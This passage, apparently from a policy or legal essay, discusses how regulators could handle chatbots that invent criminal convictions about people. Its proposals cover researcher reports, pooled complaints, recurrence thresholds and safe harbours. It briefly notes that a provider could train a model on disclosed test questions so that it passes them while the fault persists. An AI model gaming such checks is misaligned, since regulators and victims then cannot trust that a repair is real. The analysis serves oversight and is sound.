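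A researcher could ask a chatbot about 1,000 fictional teachers, find that it invents convictions for 20 of them, and send the provider the questions and the rate. Unlike the teacher's complaint, this report would identify a tendency and give the provider a way to test the repair. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that reports from several researchers would be even more useful.

The main objection is that providers might receive more reports than they can assess, many of them trivial or wrong, and that some reports would show attackers what to do. A standard form and a period of confidentiality would reduce both problems. Disclosure also does not force a provider to repair the model. A provider could train its model on the researcher's 1,000 questions and leave the underlying tendency almost unchanged, so someone would have to keep a second set of questions secret to test the repair.

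### Pooled cases and a threshold for investigation

A regulator could also require providers to group similar complaints into one case. If staff close 200 complaints about invented convictions separately, each may look like an isolated error. A combined file might show that 150 of the victims share a name with a real offender, which would point to a fault in how the system tells people apart. The Code of Practice already lets companies put similar incidents in one report to save paperwork, but it does not require them to compare the incidents.

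Grouping reports works only as well as the categories used, as General Motors' ignition switch case showed. A single file can also mix faults with different causes. A company could use a pooled case to delay helping individuals, so it should still have to block each reported accusation while it looks for the cause.

A stronger rule would require an investigation after a fault recurs a set number of times. For example, a provider that received five valid reports of the same type of false accusation within a year might have to identify the cause and tell a regulator what it had changed. Most notice rules treat each complaint separately and impose no such duty.

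But a fixed number would treat companies very unequally. Suppose a fault appears in one answer in ten million, and 2 per cent of victims report it. A provider giving a billion answers a day would receive two reports a day and reach a threshold of five within three days. One giving 100,000 answers a day would take about 68 years to reach it, so in practice it would never have to investigate the same fault. A threshold based on the rate of harm would be fairer, but the regulator would need usage figures and tests of its own. Organised groups could also try to trigger investigations with false reports, so only verified complaints should count.

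All these duties may discourage companies from looking for faults, which is Hamdani's objection to rules based on knowledge. SB 53's deadline, for example, starts only when a developer discovers an incident. A threshold also gives companies a reason to classify similar complaints as different. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to search police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

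American pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI regulator could offer companies similar protection from fines without affecting victims' right to compensation. A company might report a fault to gain this protection and then do nothing about it, so the protection would have to end if the same fault caused harm again and the company had made no serious attempt to repair it.
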